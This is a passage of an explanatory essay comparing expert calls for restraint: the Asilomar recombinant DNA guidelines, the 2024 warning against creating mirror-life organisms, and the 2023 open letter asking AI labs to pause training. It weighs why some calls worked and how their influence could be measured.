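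They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms without compelling evidence that these would be safe. They wanted funders to announce that they would not pay for attempts. They would allow research to continue on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on a large US government grant for mirror cell research, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* (2026). Several other authors had also regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026) reports that their own analysis changed their minds. So these scientists changed their views because they studied the question together, before there was a public statement.

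Two members of the campaign wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped and no scientist still had that goal. This is important evidence, but it comes from the campaign itself, whose members could have missed a project that nobody had told them about.

Scientific and policy bodies clearly took up the warning about mirror life. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar text. The National Academies began a study. In June, scientists at the Institut Pasteur in Paris called for international action, according to a Financial Times report carried by the Greek site Euro2day, and conferences in Manchester and Singapore followed. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a warning in 2026, and in July RAND proposed a strategy to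 stop anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, according to the news site KZ24. NTI and its Chinese partner had taken the same position in February.

Binding rules have been slower to arrive. Some funders signed the 2025 text, but *The Economist* was still urging countries in 2026 to agree not to fund mirror organisms, according to KZ24. It also called for controls on orders for unusual biochemical ingredients and limits on AI systems that could help make such organisms. *The Straits Times* called for global rules that October.

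It is too early to say whether the warning prevented anything. The scientists had estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so none would exist in 2026 even without the warning. Ting Zhu, who works on mirror-image systems at Westlake University in China, supported caution but told Chemistry World that he did not expect a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future (*Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*, 2024). So far, the warning has measurably changed only what scientists plan to do and what advisory bodies discuss.

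### The letter that asked for a pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a pause that included all key developers and that outsiders could verify. The laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules. If the laboratories refused to pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

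Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and thousands of others signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. No leading developer announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

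The request specified a date and a length, but its threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", was hard to apply. There was no agreed measure of a model's power, and OpenAI had not published how much computing it had used to train GPT-4. A company could not easily have proved that it was complying, which made it riskier for its rivals to stop.

The letter may still have affected the agenda. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describe how the breakthrough in generative AI and the reactions to it, including the letter, started a much-needed public debate. Britain held the Bletchley summit about seven months after the letter appeared. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had given ministers reason enough to worry, and the letter's organisers had asked for a pause rather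 than a summit.

### What separates the three cases

| | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Leading researchers in the field | 38 scientists, some of whom had wanted to build mirror cells | Scientists, entrepreneurs and many others, but not the heads of the three leading developers |
| Request | Defer listed experiments, then match precautions to risk | Create no mirror organisms without compelling evidence of safety | Train nothing more powerful than GPT-4 for six months |
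| Signatories' control | High, and the NIH funded much of the work | High over their own work | Low |
| Cost of complying | Delay and better laboratories | A distant research goal | Possible loss of customers and of a lead over rivals |
| What followed | Federal guidelines in 1976 | A reported halt, conferences and official advice | Public debate, but no pause |

Experts' control over the research seems to matter most. Berg could stop his own experiments immediately, but Bengio could not stop OpenAI's. The recombinant DNA researchers and the scientists who warned about mirror life could also set an example for colleagues who wanted their respect and depended on the same funders.

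People are also less likely to follow expert advice that requires sacrifices, but Asilomar shows that they sometimes do. Berg had already spent tens of thousands of dollars adapting his laboratory, and the new precautions would require more. He also had to delay experiments he wanted to do. Stopping work on mirror life requires giving up much less, since the useful molecules are exempt. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that people estimate a mirror organism would cost $500 million to $1 billion to build. Hardly anyone could do that without a large funder, so a refusal by funders would make it much less likely that anyone builds one.

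Mint attributes the halt in work on mirror life to five conditions. The field agreed that the harm could not be contained, the work had no commercial funding, the research community was small, no state had staked its competitive position on the work, and the pioneers were willing to give it up. Mint suggests that without all five, some scientists might still be pursuing mirror life.

The AI developers of 2023 met hardly any of these conditions, so the list fits that case well. It fits Asilomar less well, because scientists there disagreed about the hazards and several companies had sent researchers. Even so, the pause held for the experiments it covered until there were guidelines. The conditions probably make restraint easier, but one success is not enough evidence that all of them are necessary.

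Most requests about AI-enabled biological risk fall between these cases. A synthesis company can screen its own orders, and a university can choose not to release a model. But a non-profit that asks every AI developer to withhold biological abilities depends on competing companies it does not control. Boulanin and colleagues call this a collective action problem. They conclude that self-governance will not be enough, and that governments need to set minimum standards together.

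### Criticisms and replies

Many statements are too vague for anyone to violate. A call for "technical guardrails", for example, rules out almost nothing. Organisers can reply that broad wording gets rivals to sign, and research partly supports them, since experts seem to influence the start of a debate more than its outcome. But someone then has to write the details. Berg and colleagues combined general principles with levels of risk and a list of experiments to defer, so laboratory heads knew what to do.

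Some signatories have a commercial interest. A company may support rules that burden its rivals or another industry, or warn of great danger partly because this makes its product sound powerful. But a commercial interest does not make a claim false, and the people who know most about a technology often earn their living from it. A more useful test is whether signatories ask for measures that would burden themselves. The scientists at Asilomar passed this test when they restricted their own experiments, but did less well later, when some lobbied against a federal law.

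A few funders and organisers decide who attends, as they did in 1975, when Berg's committee chose participants largely through recommendations from people it knew. The committee invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist and member of the radical group Science for the People. When he could not come, the organisers turned down the junior colleague he suggested because they wanted senior scientists. They also kept biological warfare, and the question of whether to do the research at all, off the main agenda. So few people work on mirror life that Smith thinks a newcomer could become their country's policy expert on it within a few weeks or months.

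Organisers answer that a technical meeting needs people who understand the subject, and that few others will pay for work on a remote danger. The NIH handled this better by putting the experts' draft before a second committee, which included ethicists, a judge and two students, and by inviting environmental groups and other organisations to comment. The experts still did the technical work, but outsiders could challenge the text before it took effect.

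Few of the experts behind these statements work in poorer countries. Only five of the 43 signatories of the AIxBio Global Forum's statement work in Africa or Latin America. The mirror life group represented poorer countries somewhat better, with members in Brazil and India. But when two of its authors listed where support was growing, they named Asia, Europe, South America and the United States, and not Africa. Organisers can add signatories later, as NTI has done, but by then the text is fixed. A precaution that a Stanford laboratory can afford may also force a laboratory in a poorer country to close.

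Some expert claims go beyond the evidence. In 2024, Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins and her co-authors urged governments in *Science* to evaluate certain biological models before release. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, told Axios that researchers first needed to understand what such models could do. The warning about mirror life is open to a similar objection, since nobody has observed a mirror organism. British science advisers noted that a bacterium's reversed structure might help it evade immunity but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells.

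People who favor acting early usually reply that waiting for proof could mean waiting until the harm occurs. The history of recombinant DNA gives some support to both sides. Workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the worst fears would not come true, so the early rules were stricter than they needed to be. But the NIH relaxed them as the evidence came in, and the research flourished. The excess caution did little harm because the rules were easy to change. Mirror life is a harder case because no one can test a mirror organism's safety without making one, although scientists can study how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules.

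A long report on how dangerous an organism might be can also attract people who want to use it, and Think Global Health acknowledges that an extremist group might want mirror bacteria. In April 1940, physicists outside Germany, Japan and Italy agreed not to publish nuclear results that might help those countries build a bomb. Silence may suit a small group keeping a secret, but it cannot persuade a funder to change its rules. The case for publishing the mirror life warning was strong because the technology was years away and funders could still act. The case is weaker if an attacker could use the information now. Microsoft's team dealt with that problem by publishing its findings on DNA screening while restricting access to the sensitive details.

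### How to tell whether a statement mattered

The influence of expert statements is hard to prove because the same event often prompts both the statement and the government's action. Officials also tend to consult experts who already agree with them, so a policy may match a statement without having been influenced by it. Private advice may have more effect than a public letter but leave no public record. Accounts from the people involved may exaggerate a statement's influence, since organisers have reason to claim credit and ministers like to say that they listened to scientists.

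Haas describes the necessary research as "straightforward but painstaking". A researcher identifies the experts and what they believed, traces whom they met and when, and works out what else could realistically have happened. The researcher then looks for rival explanations and compares countries and periods where the experts were active with those where they were not.

Dated drafts would answer much of the question of whether expert statements change policy. If the White House released its drafts of the November 2026 policy on DNA synthesis, readers could see whether anything changed after the open letter in June. Delegation lists, briefing notes and testimony would show which experts reached the people drafting the text. For companies, minutes of the meetings that set a risk threshold would provide similar evidence. Interviews help, but people tend to overstate their own role in events.

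Comparisons between signatories and non-signatories have to account for what each group was doing beforehand. Suppose ten DNA sellers sign a pledge to screen orders and ten similar sellers do not. Eight of the signatories and three of the others were already screening. A year later, nine signatories and four non-signatories screen. Those later figures alone would make the pledge look very effective, but each group has gained only one seller, so there is no sign that the pledge did anything.

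A researcher could test whether the December 2024 warning about mirror life changed research by counting grant applications for self-reproducing mirror cells before and after it, and comparing the trend with applications for ordinary synthetic cells, which the warning did not recommend stopping. Funders hold these records. A fall in only the mirror-cell applications would be better evidence of an effect than the authors' impression that everyone has stopped.

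Organisers could make a statement's effect easier to judge by writing down in advance what they expect to change, who would have to change it and by when. The Red Lines campaign did part of this by setting a deadline of the end of 2026. Most of the other forums set no deadline.
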